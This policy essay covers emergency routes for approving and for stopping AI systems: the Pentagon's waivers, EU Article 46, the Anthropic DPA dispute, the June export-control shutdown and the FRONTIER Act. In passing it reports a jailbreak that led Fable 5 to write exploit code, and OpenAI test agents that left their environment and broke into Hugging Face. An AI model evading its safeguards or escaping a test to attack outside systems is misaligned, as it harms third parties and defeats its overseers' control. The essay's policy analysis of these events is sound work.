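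AI tools now find software flaws much faster than people fix them. In Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by AI, the security firm VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026). About 4% had therefore been fixed. The true rate may be somewhat higher, since some reports are probably recent and the ledger can lag behind the repairs.

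Approval can't explain much of this gap, because maintainers can generally publish a fix as soon as it is ready. But first they have to confirm that the flaw is real, write the fix and check that it doesn't break anything else. Many widely used programs depend on a few volunteers to do this work. Microsoft, which has a large paid staff, fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October, more than in any earlier full year, as Krebs on Security reported in *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (October 2026).

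Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026) put the year's total above 100,000 by mid-November, but attackers still exploit only about 1.4% of flaws, so the backlog is less alarming than its size suggests. Maintainers therefore need help identifying urgent reports at least as much as they need more reports. Approval can become the slow step later, when a fix exists and an agency or device maker has to install it.

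### Replacing encryption

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026) doesn't name the algorithms or describe an immediate threat to the public. It says the weaknesses don't affect the newer US post-quantum standards, which cryptographers designed to withstand future quantum computers. Three days earlier, the National Security Agency had urged operators of the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" their switch to those standards. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery is valid and concerns algorithms now in use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (December 2026).

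The US government published the first of the new standards in 2024, and private companies can adopt them at any time. Anthropic and OpenAI know more about these weaknesses than almost anyone, yet even after moving up their schedules, they expect to switch in the first half of 2027. The switch takes time because an organization has to find every place where it uses the old methods, including inside products it bought from others. Some older devices can't be updated, and both ends of a connection have to support the new method before either can rely on it.

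Federal agencies also generally have to use encryption software that has passed a government validation programme, and validation has often taken more than a year. This step is a good candidate for emergency authorization, because officials could provisionally accept software that a laboratory has already tested. They could also require agencies to run the new method alongside the old one, so that a mistake in the new software wouldn't leave data less protected than before. But emergency authorization wouldn't help an agency that hasn't worked out where its old encryption is.

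### China's attempt to prepare first

China has tried to plan its response to AI emergencies before they happen. Its Emergency Response Law sets out four phases: preventing and preparing for emergencies, watching for early signs, responding and rescuing people, and rebuilding afterwards. The government has used this framework for natural disasters, severe accidents and disease outbreaks. In February 2025 it added AI security incidents to the dangers listed in its national emergency plan, alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*.

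In September 2025 a national standards committee, TC260, issued guidelines that apply the four phases to generative AI services. They sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity. Under the guidelines, companies should prepare for emergencies, monitor their models' inputs and outputs in real time, act quickly when an emergency occurs and assess their response afterwards. A severity scale like this could have helped the OpenAI staff who looked at the June 27 alert, if it had specified which level requires stopping a test. But the guidelines concern AI services, so they may not cover an experiment inside a laboratory.

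China has both preparedness and approval, so it doesn't show that preparedness can replace approval. Since 2023, providers of many public-facing AI models have had to register them and pass a security assessment before release. To pass, they must show, among other things, that a model upholds "core socialist values". The paper finds that current rules mainly target harmful content and ordinary security problems, and that measures for preventing catastrophes are underdeveloped. It recommends that developers commit in advance to specific precautions for when a model becomes dangerously capable. These commitments would fill in the first two phases, which are also the ones that failed at OpenAI.

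### Where approval does take time

Supporters of fast-track approval can accept nearly all of this and still point to cases where approval causes delays. Federal agencies, including those that run hospitals and sell electricity, need an authorization to operate (ATO) before they can use a new repair tool, no matter how many people are ready to install it.

How much time fast-track approval would save depends on the other steps. Suppose an agency needs five months to approve a tool and one month to install it. Cutting approval to two weeks would bring the tool into use after about six weeks instead of six months. But if the agency must first spend two years replacing machines that can't run the tool, it could finish the ordinary approval in the meantime, so fast-track approval would save no time.

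Private hospitals don't need an ATO, and the FDA doesn't ordinarily need to review a medical device change that only fixes a security flaw. But an AI agent that rewrites a device's software by itself would be a harder case, and an emergency route might help there.

Reusable approvals can also reduce some of these delays, whether or not there is an emergency. Rasser credits FedRAMP with speeding up agencies' adoption of cloud services by giving them a security approval they could reuse. An AI repair tool that one agency has tested thoroughly shouldn't need a full review at the next.

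Even a true emergency review would depend on earlier preparation. Rasser thinks a government body could examine an urgent security claim about a model in 72 hours, because it would only be checking the claim against test results it already held. A body without those results would need much longer, or have to rely on what the developer told it.

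## The case that emergency routes would let dangerous systems through

An emergency gives officials a reason to accept a developer's word about a system instead of testing it themselves. If the law makes an exception for urgent needs, an applicant only has to show urgency. Critics of emergency authorization argue that no law can reserve fast-track approval for protective measures, because almost any powerful system protects somebody. A drone that chooses its own targets protects the soldiers behind it, and an AI agent that repairs a hospital's software could also break into a power company's.

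The applicants with the most to gain from emergency authorization are often the best placed to argue for it. A military command or a large AI company can quickly get senior people to explain why its system can't wait, while few people have as strong an interest in defending the normal review.

Critics also expect the pressure to approve systems quickly to be greatest in a crisis, when checking matters most. People then use systems in conditions developers never planned for, sometimes against an enemy trying to make them fail, and the staff who would normally notice a fault are busy. Some mistakes are also permanent. The FDA can revoke an emergency authorization and stop further doses, but if a government cleared an open model too early, everyone who had downloaded the files would keep them.

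A tightly written law might limit a fast lane to tools with a specific job, like the hospital repair agent, as supporters would argue. But governments have already written exceptions that cover AI, and the American ones are loose.

### The Pentagon's Barrier Removal Board

The Pentagon's AI strategy (Department of War, 2026), which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on January 9, created a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly. The board can waive "non-statutory requirements" that hold up AI projects and refer other obstacles to more senior officials.

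Non-statutory requirements are rules written by officials rather than Congress. Hegseth named the areas where he wanted obstacles removed, including data sharing, authorizations to operate (ATOs), testing, certification and contracting. The board can't override a statute, such as the federal law that requires realistic operational testing before a major weapons programme goes into full production. But an AI model that the Pentagon buys as software may never count as a major weapons programme, and the rules for testing it come largely from the department's own policies, as does much of the ATO process. The board can therefore probably waive most of the checks that a new AI tool would face.

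The strategy calls for a "wartime approach" to these obstacles, and Hegseth told officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war". He wrote this before the war with Iran began in late February. He also described military AI as a race that would last "for the foreseeable future", so this kind of emergency has no obvious end. The board needs no formal finding about a particular threat, whereas the FDA's emergency route requires one.

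The strategy also sets no criteria for granting waivers and no expiry date for them. It doesn't require the board to publish waivers or to have the skipped reviews done later.

The board would also speed up protective tools, including the kind of AI repair agent that needs an ATO. But none of the seven leading projects in the department's strategy has AI safety or software repair as its main purpose. They include drone swarms, AI agents for planning and carrying out attacks, faster conversion of intelligence into weapons, and chatbots for the department's three million staff. This is some of the best evidence for the critics' prediction about who would use an open-ended fast lane.

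Hegseth also wants the newest AI models in military use within 30 days of their public release, and he made this a "primary procurement criterion". He argues that troops shouldn't have to work with models that are months or years old. This has some merit, because an old model keeps its weaknesses and a newer one may be harder to trick. But the 30 days have to cover installation, security approval and any testing on military tasks.

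Serious faults can take longer than that to find. Even OpenAI, watching its own agents on its own systems, took about eight weeks after the first warning signs to discover that the agents had attacked Hugging Face. A military tester with less access might still be working on one model when the next arrives.

The strategy's performance measures also favour speed. Project leaders report monthly on how fast they deploy, and future funding depends mainly on how much people use a system and how much it helps their mission. Failures would affect funding only indirectly, by reducing a system's measured usefulness.

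Some of the planned changes would save time without removing a check. For instance, "ATO reciprocity" lets one part of the department accept a security approval that another part has already granted. A waiver is different because nobody has done the review.

The law firm Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* tells contractors to expect shorter timelines for testing and authorization. It also suggests companies may need separate product lines to meet the department's demands. A separate military version of a model could be riskier because millions of ordinary users would no longer be finding its faults.

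### Waiving the review of autonomous weapons

The Pentagon has a much older exception for autonomous weapons, which, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. Its *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) requires three senior officials to approve most such weapons before formal development. Two of those officials and a different third official must approve the weapon again before troops receive it.

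In the first review, officials check that the design lets commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". They also check that the weapon will break off an attack, or request further input from its operator, if it can't stay within the time and area its commander intended. By the second review, officials should have test results from realistic conditions, including enemy attempts to interfere. They must also verify that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it doesn't behave as intended.

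Any of the four officials who take part in these reviews can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive them "in cases of urgent military need". The directive doesn't define urgent military need, limit how long a waiver lasts, or require the officials to complete the review afterwards.

The waiver removes only the senior review. The directive's testing rules still apply, and lawyers must still examine the weapon. But senior officials would no longer check whether the testing was good enough, which would give the people running a rushed programme more room to judge their own tests.

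The Barrier Removal Board may also be able to remove the tests. Directive 3000.09 is Pentagon policy, not a statute, so its testing rules look like "non-statutory requirements". But the January strategy doesn't mention the directive, and the directive gives its own waiver power to the deputy secretary. It isn't clear which document would take precedence.

Congress could settle part of this by putting the rules into law so that the board couldn't waive them. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would do so, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft also includes testing criteria and a central record of failures and near misses. The bill relies on the Pentagon's operational testing office to judge whether the weapons work as expected, but the Pentagon's latest budget request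 would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. The House Armed Services Committee included an "Artificial Intelligence Model Rapid Deployment Framework" in its own draft.

The directive's exemption for defensive weapons is a better model for a fast lane. An autonomous system that shoots down incoming missiles to protect a base or a crewed ship doesn't need the senior review, as long as a human supervises it and it targets objects rather than people. The exemption depends on what the weapon does and requires no emergency declaration. Supporters of a fast lane can cite it as proof that officials can write a narrow exception for protective systems, though critics can point out that the same officials also wrote the urgent-need waiver, which has no such limits.

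Outsiders know little about how the department has used the waiver. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) describes the department as "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the directive or which weapons have gone through review. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) noted that the United States was not known to have lethal autonomous weapons in its inventory, so the department may have had few occasions to use the waiver.

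Under the defence act for fiscal year 2026, the Pentagon must now report waivers of the directive to the congressional defence committees, including the type of weapon, the reason and the expected duration, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organisation, counts this among the act's most notable AI provisions. The requirement wouldn't cover every waiver from the Barrier Removal Board, because many of the board's decisions will concern software that isn't part of a weapon.

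In NSPM-11, the national security memorandum of June 5, President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. *Defining Autonomy*, from the think tank CSIS, notes that the directive had never before had a fixed revision schedule. A week after the memorandum, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Hegseth about the risks of a hurried update. He asked how the department would limit the danger if the new version sped up deployment, compressed testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgment.

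The deadline fell in early September, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. In mid-August the Department of War's *DoW Issuances*, the official list of directives, still showed the January 2023 version. No revised text appears to have been published since then, so the effect on the waiver is unknown. The Pentagon must notify the defence committees within 30 days of any change and explain its reasons.

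The directive's limited coverage may be a larger gap. Software that picks out possible targets for a person to approve doesn't need the senior review, so nobody has to request a waiver for it. The directive doesn't cover cyber weapons at all. CSIS argues for treating the whole chain of software and decisions that leads to an attack as a weapon system, which would require a new definition. Without one, a general-purpose AI model could shape many decisions to use force without senior review.

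### Europe's emergency exception

Article 46 of the EU AI Act is probably the closest thing in any major AI law to an emergency use authorization. It lets a national regulator allow the sale or use of a high-risk AI system in its own country before the system has passed its conformity assessment. The regulator needs a justified request and "exceptional reasons" of one of four kinds:

- public security
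- the protection of people's lives and health
- the protection of the environment
- the protection of key industrial and infrastructure assets

The authorization lasts for a limited period while the ordinary assessment continues, and the assessment must finish "without undue delay". The act doesn't set a maximum number of days.

Article 46 is stricter than the FDA's emergency route in one important way. The FDA can accept weaker evidence that a product works, but the European regulator must conclude that the AI system meets the act's ordinary requirements, such as those on accuracy, data quality and human oversight. The exception therefore affects when a system can be released more than the standard it must meet. It is less clear how a regulator could reach that conclusion before the assessment is complete, especially if it has few technical staff.

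The regulator must also tell the European Commission and the other member states about each authorization, and they have 15 days to object. If the Commission finds the authorization unjustified, the regulator must withdraw it.

In an urgent situation, police and civil protection authorities, such as disaster response agencies, may start using a high-risk system without authorization. The grounds must be either exceptional reasons of public security or a specific, substantial and imminent threat to someone's life or physical safety. They must then request authorization without undue delay, during or after the use. If the regulator refuses, they must stop immediately and discard all the results.

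Discarding the results may not undo the harm. Suppose police use an unassessed system to match faces in recorded video, and it wrongly identifies a man as a bombing suspect. If the regulator refuses authorization two days later, the police must delete the match, but they may already have searched his home and questioned his employer. The police also don't have to share sensitive operational details with the Commission or other governments, which makes such mistakes harder for those bodies to spot.

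The four grounds would cover many protective systems, including one that keeps a water network running during an attack. They would also cover the face-matching system, which partly confirms the critics' claim that an exception can't be limited to safety measures. But Article 46 weakens their broader case, because the legislators kept the ordinary standard and let outsiders overturn a decision. These safeguards don't restrain Europe's armed forces, because the AI Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

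The Article 46 exception matters only once the conformity assessment is compulsory. For most high-risk systems, the original date was August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying it until as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring and policing, and until August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. The proposal did not change Article 46 itself, but under its timetable regulators would have little use for the exception before the end of 2027. The resulting law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), appeared nine days before the original date. Its preamble attributes part of the heavy compliance burden to delays in technical standards and in national arrangements for conformity assessment.

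### The threat to use the Defense Production Act

In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use an emergency law to get around Anthropic's safeguards. The Pentagon had agreed in its contract not to use the company's Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, but Hegseth's January strategy then required new wording in AI contracts to permit "any lawful use".

On February 24 Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave him until that Friday to agree. Hegseth said he would otherwise use the Defense Production Act (DPA) to make the company provide its technology on the Pentagon's terms.

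The next day, in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, University of Minnesota law professor Rozenshtein (2026) examined what the act could compel. He assumed that Hegseth meant Title I, and his answer depended on what the government demanded.

| Possible demand | Rozenshtein's assessment |
|---|---|
| Serve the Pentagon before other customers | Well established, and not in dispute |
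| Provide Claude without the contract's restrictions | Contested, with the act's broad wording arguably favouring the government |
| Retrain Claude to remove its safeguards | Harder to justify, because the result looks like a new product |

The Pentagon regularly uses its priority power, including to buy software. The other two demands would need broader powers in Title I. These let the president require companies to accept contracts, and let him allocate materials, services and facilities on whatever conditions he considers necessary for national defence. The government used them to ration metals during the Korean War and to redirect medical supplies during the pandemic, but courts have rarely ruled on their limits.

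Much depends on whether the government can order a product that a company doesn't already sell, as some agencies have assumed. James Baker, a former military appeals judge whom Rozenshtein cites, thinks Congress would have needed to state such a power clearly, and it did not. The major questions doctrine supports his view. Under the act's regulations, a company can normally refuse an order for something it doesn't supply, although the Commerce Department can direct otherwise.

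The parties would therefore probably argue over what counts as "Claude". The government would see Claude without the contract's restrictions as the same model on different terms. Anthropic could reply that the restrictions are part of the service and that it sells no version without them.

Retraining would be a bigger step. Rozenshtein compares it to the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. In one of those cases a magistrate judge refused to compel Apple, finding that Congress had chosen not to grant the power. The government would have a stronger basis under the DPA, which explicitly lets it compel companies. But Anthropic could argue that its training choices are speech and that the First Amendment protects it from having to change them. The courts haven't settled that question.

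Rozenshtein also thought that Hegseth might not need to win in court, because a credible threat alone could change a company's behaviour. The act carries criminal penalties, so a company would probably obey under protest and ask a judge to block the order. Hegseth had also described Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, which is hard to reconcile with threatening to use a law that assumes the country needs its product.

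After the deadline, the government pursued the supply-chain argument. On February 27 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then directed the Pentagon to designate the company a supply-chain risk and bar defence contractors from working with it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Courts therefore didn't decide whether the DPA could have forced Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions.

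In June the administration used contracts to get much of what Hegseth had wanted. NSPM-11 orders agencies to end contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products, as the law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) explains. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* reports that the memo also bars a company from withdrawing a deployed model from military use on its own, even if it has safety concerns. This is an important exception, since a developer can generally shut down its own model whenever it likes.

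The dispute supports the critics' fear that officials will use emergency powers against safeguards. It is less relevant to a law modelled on the FDA's emergency authority, which would permit the use of a product but couldn't force anyone to supply it. It is also reasonable to argue that elected governments, rather than companies, should decide which lawful military uses are acceptable. Rozenshtein would prefer Congress to write the rules, and he thinks the dispute arose because it hadn't.

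The DPA's powers to compel also expire. At the time of the dispute, Congress had most recently extended them through September 2026, so a new Title I order would now be lawful only if Congress has extended the act again. The section on voluntary agreements, which can protect cooperating companies from antitrust claims, is permanent.

### Delay as a military risk

The law article *Governance as a “Blocker”* argues that the January strategy treats oversight and speed as a zero-sum trade-off and turns governance "from a baseline into a negotiable exception". Project leaders ordinarily have to pass the security review and the tests, but under the strategy they can ask the board to remove these requirements, and the people responsible for the checks may have to justify keeping them.

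The article also objects to the "any lawful use" wording because it shifts responsibility for managing risk from the company to the government. The government would take on that responsibility while allowing itself to skip its own checks. If a company's restriction and a Pentagon test would each have caught the same fault, the new arrangement could remove both.

The department answers that delay also harms people. Hegseth said in a January speech that obstacles to security approval, testing and contracting are "now treated as operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences", according to the department's own news service (Lopez, *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*). A soldier may die because a system that could have stopped an incoming drone was still awaiting approval, and an enemy may not wait for its own reviewers. Supporters of fast-track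 approval for AI safety measures make the same argument about hospitals and cyberattacks, so they can't easily dismiss it when the Pentagon makes it.

But the argument works only if someone compares the two risks for the system in question. Hegseth decides the comparison in advance in his strategy, stating that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He is probably right about a chatbot that drafts routine emails, but a poorly aligned AI agent that helps carry out attacks could cause strikes on the wrong people, and every copy of the agent would have the same fault. The strategy covers both kinds of system and gives no figures for the harm caused by past delays.

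The critics' evidence is also limited. It mostly concerns how officials wrote the rules, and the Pentagon discloses too little about its waivers for outsiders to connect one with a failure. That is a reason to require disclosure and time limits, and officials have already written such conditions into NSPM-11. Under that memorandum, an agency can get a waiver to keep working with an AI company that repeatedly breaks its policy, but for at most one year, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). The agency must also report the waiver to the president's science and national security advisers. The January strategy attaches neither condition to a waiver of safety testing.

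## The case for an emergency power to stop an AI model

Time limits and disclosure matter as much when a government stops an AI system as when it waives a test. Some lawmakers and policy experts think AI needs the reverse of an emergency use authorization, a fast and lawful way to restrict a model already in use. Their best evidence comes from June 2026, when the US government took two models offline without a law written for that purpose.

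### Eighteen days offline

On June 9, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer, and only a small group of trusted organizations could use it, for defensive security work. The government had helped test Fable's safeguards, and a person close to Anthropic told Reuters that officials had approved the launch, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

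Researchers at Amazon then found a "jailbreak", a way of phrasing requests that gets around a model's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the technique led Fable to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The government had heard about it by Friday.

At 5:21 that afternoon, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter from the Commerce Department. The company needed a licence before any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, could use either model anywhere in the world. The requirement would last "until further notice", according to the copy quoted in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

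Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a source close to the company gave a slightly different account, saying officials phoned and, without giving details, asked it to take Fable down within 90 minutes. The letter didn't explain the specific danger either, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

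Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Commerce loosened the order on June 26, letting Anthropic restore Mythos to named organizations. On June 30, after 18 days, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls, and Fable returned the next day. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes him as saying that the department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". The word "approve" is striking because the White House had disclaimed any licensing requirement four weeks earlier.

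According to Lutnick's letter, Anthropic committed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for releasing models, and report malicious activity. The exact terms aren't public. As Spencer Fane points out, the department also kept the right to reimpose the controls, without defining what would justify doing so or offering a hearing if it did.

Anthropic also added the filter against Amazon's technique that the department's testing centre checked in June. But the filter also stops more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, and those requests go to an older model, Opus 4.8.

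### The dispute over the danger

The administration and Anthropic still disagree about whether there was an emergency. David Sacks, a presidential adviser, said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). He also said that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model (Tom's Hardware, *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*). Administration officials told Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the full hacking abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model.

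Anthropic denies that it refused to fix anything. It says the flaws Fable found were minor and already known, and that weaker models could find them too. When it tested the exploit code, every model it tried could produce the same demonstration, including Haiku 4.5 (one of Anthropic's smaller models) and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

Anthropic had an interest in that result, but outside experts mostly took its side. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and specialists signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reported that dozens of practitioners called the controls misguided. Anthropic says the government's own testers later agreed that both the original and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

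On the public evidence, the demonstration itself doesn't look like an emergency. Officials may have worried more that a technique that exposed a minor flaw could also expose a serious one, and they had no agreed way to judge that risk. Anthropic is now drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Under the current draft, severity depends on how much the jailbreak adds to what an attacker can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily other people could find it.

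Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau that issues these letters, defended the decision to a House committee in July. He said it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks, and confirmed there had been no interagency review (S&P Global, 2026). An ordinary export licence application goes to the State, Defense and Energy departments, but an "is informed" letter doesn't need their sign-off, which is one reason Commerce can issue one so quickly.

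Kessler also saw an advantage in the precedent, because companies that ignore the voluntary review in the June executive order now know that the bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit their models. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that major policies increasingly come in private letters to single companies, when they should be rules that apply to everyone.

### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

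The letter relied on two export provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first lets the Commerce Department impose interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The second lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used the first provision before.

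It is unclear whether either provision covers what Fable's users do. They send questions and receive answers while the model stays on servers. Export rules treat "releasing" controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the Commerce Department has said potential access to a technology isn't a release. The department has also treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

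Commerce could reply that foreign companies can copy much of a model's ability by asking it huge numbers of questions and training their own model on the answers. This is a real risk, and Anthropic has complained about it. But the rules on deemed exports exclude the machine-readable form of ordinary software, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. The Harvard Law Review essay therefore doubts that ordinary use of a model becomes an export just because it could allow copying.

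Rozenshtein is somewhat less critical of the government and calls its legal framework plausible on its face. He suggests that some of a model's answers could count as controlled technology if they help people build hacking tools. But he notes that in January the House passed a bill extending export controls to remote access, which would probably have been unnecessary if the law already covered such access.

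A customer has challenged the order in court. Supporters of a new emergency power see the legal doubt as a safety problem as well as a problem for Anthropic. If a model really were helping people attack power stations, its developer could refuse to comply and keep the model running while lawyers argued about the meaning of "export".

Export law is also a poor fit for a dangerous model because it restricts only foreigners' access. The June order shut Fable down for everyone because Anthropic couldn't tell which users were foreign. A company that checked passports could have kept the model running for Americans, including criminals.

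In its June 12 statement, Anthropic also supported letting the government block unsafe releases through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Amodei had made a similar argument in an essay days before the letter arrived.

### Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act

Section 8 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which covers emergency orders, is the most detailed version of this power so far. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the bill in July. It mainly requires audits and public reports from large AI developers, and it supplies legal text for one part of a broader draft they had already released, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

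The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a frontier model after finding that it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning one that is present or impending. The risk must be foreseeable and material. It must also involve a single incident that would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, with the model doing at least one of the following:

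- giving help that isn't publicly available to someone developing or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- escaping the control of its developer or a user

An order could cover a model's development and use inside the company as well as its public release. This matters because an internal prototype carried out most of the July break-in at Hugging Face. The secretary could also tailor the order, for example by banning a single use or allowing the model to run only with a particular safeguard.

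In an urgent case, the secretary could issue a provisional order based on a preliminary determination, before anyone had prepared a technical assessment. The developer would normally get a warning and a chance to fix the problem first. The secretary could skip this step by explaining in writing why there was no time, but would then have to offer the chance promptly after issuing the order. A provisional order would lapse within 45 days, and the secretary couldn't issue another on substantially the same facts.

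The developer would have ten days to ask for a hearing, and the secretary would have to hold it and decide within 30 days of the request. A developer that waited until the tenth day would get a decision by day 40, shortly before the order lapsed. At the hearing, the government would have to hand over the information it had relied on and show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The bill doesn't define that term. The secretary could also choose the hearing officer, so the department would in effect be judging its own decision.

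A final order would last 90 days. It would need a written finding that gives the facts and reasons, and a technical assessment if the department has published methods for making one. The secretary could renew the order any number of times, but each renewal would need a new finding based on current facts.

Every order, provisional or final, would have to state the conditions for lifting it, and the secretary would have to lift it once the developer met them. The developer could also apply to have the order lifted and would get an answer within 14 days. Congress would receive a copy of each order within three days. The public would see final orders, with sensitive details removed, but not provisional ones.

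Before a final order, courts could hear only claims that the power itself was unconstitutional, so a mistaken provisional order could stay in force for more than six weeks without ordinary court review. A developer could challenge the final order in the federal district court in Washington, DC, which could set it aside if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. The order would stay in force during the case unless the judge suspended it.

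Violating an order could cost up to $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could face up to ten years in prison. The order would also cover altered copies of the model and any later model trained largely on its outputs, which would stop a developer from releasing the same system under a new name.

In exchange for this power, the government would have to give up its improvised ones. Federal officials, including the president, could restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk only under Section 8. A developer could ask a court to block any other action taken on that ground.

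### The June case under section 8

Under the bill, Lutnick could probably have issued a provisional order against Fable on June 12. Fable almost certainly exceeds the bill's threshold for a frontier model, 10²⁶ computing operations in training. A preliminary determination would have been enough, and on the administration's account, officials had already given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem that day. But Lutnick would have had to say what would end the order, explain how Anthropic could remove the danger, if it could, and describe the danger itself, which Anthropic had to guess at from the actual letter.

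A final order would have been much harder to justify. Anthropic says the jailbreak exposed a few minor flaws, and it is hard to see how that could lead to a billion dollars of damage in one incident. The administration says the jailbreak opened up the model's full hacking abilities. The UK test of an earlier Mythos model on a simulated corporate network showed that such abilities are serious, but officials would still have had to show that a catastrophe was "impending", and they have not done so publicly.

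Anthropic's argument that other models could do the same thing might not have helped it much. Although the bill covers only weapons assistance that "is not publicly available", which seems to favour Anthropic because anyone could use GPT-5.5, another clause excludes already public information only when it comes from somewhere "other than a foundation model". The drafters probably wanted to stop AI companies from defending themselves by citing each other's models. Anthropic would have done better to argue that people already knew about these flaws.

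Section 8 might not have brought Fable back sooner. If Anthropic had asked for a hearing on the first day, the decision could have come as late as July 12, and the provisional order could have lasted another week. The actual dispute ended on June 30. Informal bargaining can be faster than a hearing, especially when a company is losing customers every day.

The main benefit would have been a narrower order. The reported jailbreak affected Fable, yet the June letter also took Mythos away from the security teams that were using it. Under section 8, Lutnick could have left Mythos available and let Fable back online as soon as it had a filter for the jailbreak.

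The bill also has a loophole, as the June case shows. It makes section 8 the only route when officials act, at least in substantial part, because of an imminent catastrophic risk. But Lutnick's letter cited the risk that foreign military intelligence would get the models. If Congress passed the bill as written, Commerce could arguably send the same letter again, with no deadline or hearing. Anthropic would then have to persuade a judge that the government had really considered the company's model catastrophically dangerous.

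### Other proposals to stop a model

The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced on July 23 as H.R. 9917, would give the power to the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through CISA. Large AI companies would have to maintain the technical ability to shut their systems down. Ignoring an emergency order could cost $20 million a day, and breaking the bill's other rules $2 million a day.

Under the House bill, a company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and if the secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would fail automatically. A company could reach a federal appeals court much sooner than under section 8. But the bill sets no expiration date for orders, so a company that lost in court could remain under one indefinitely.

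The secretary could act only after an incident, and incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing" don't count. OpenAI could have used that exclusion in July, because its agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which the agents had left, but it doesn't define "other structured testing". The text on Lieu's website has a drafting date of July 13, eight days before OpenAI disclosed its role, so the drafters probably didn't have such a case in mind. They could close the gap by excluding only incidents that stay inside the test environment.

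Rasser's proposal differs most in who decides and how strongly the government responds. In his view, the June episode showed that the government lacked both a trusted body to judge the danger and a suitable power to act on that judgment. He proposes an independent AI security agency whose leaders serve fixed terms. For a credible and acute threat, the agency would have 72 hours to review the claim before issuing a temporary order. Outside experts would then check the evidence, and the agency would have to publish a written decision within 30 days. If it missed a deadline, the order would lapse.

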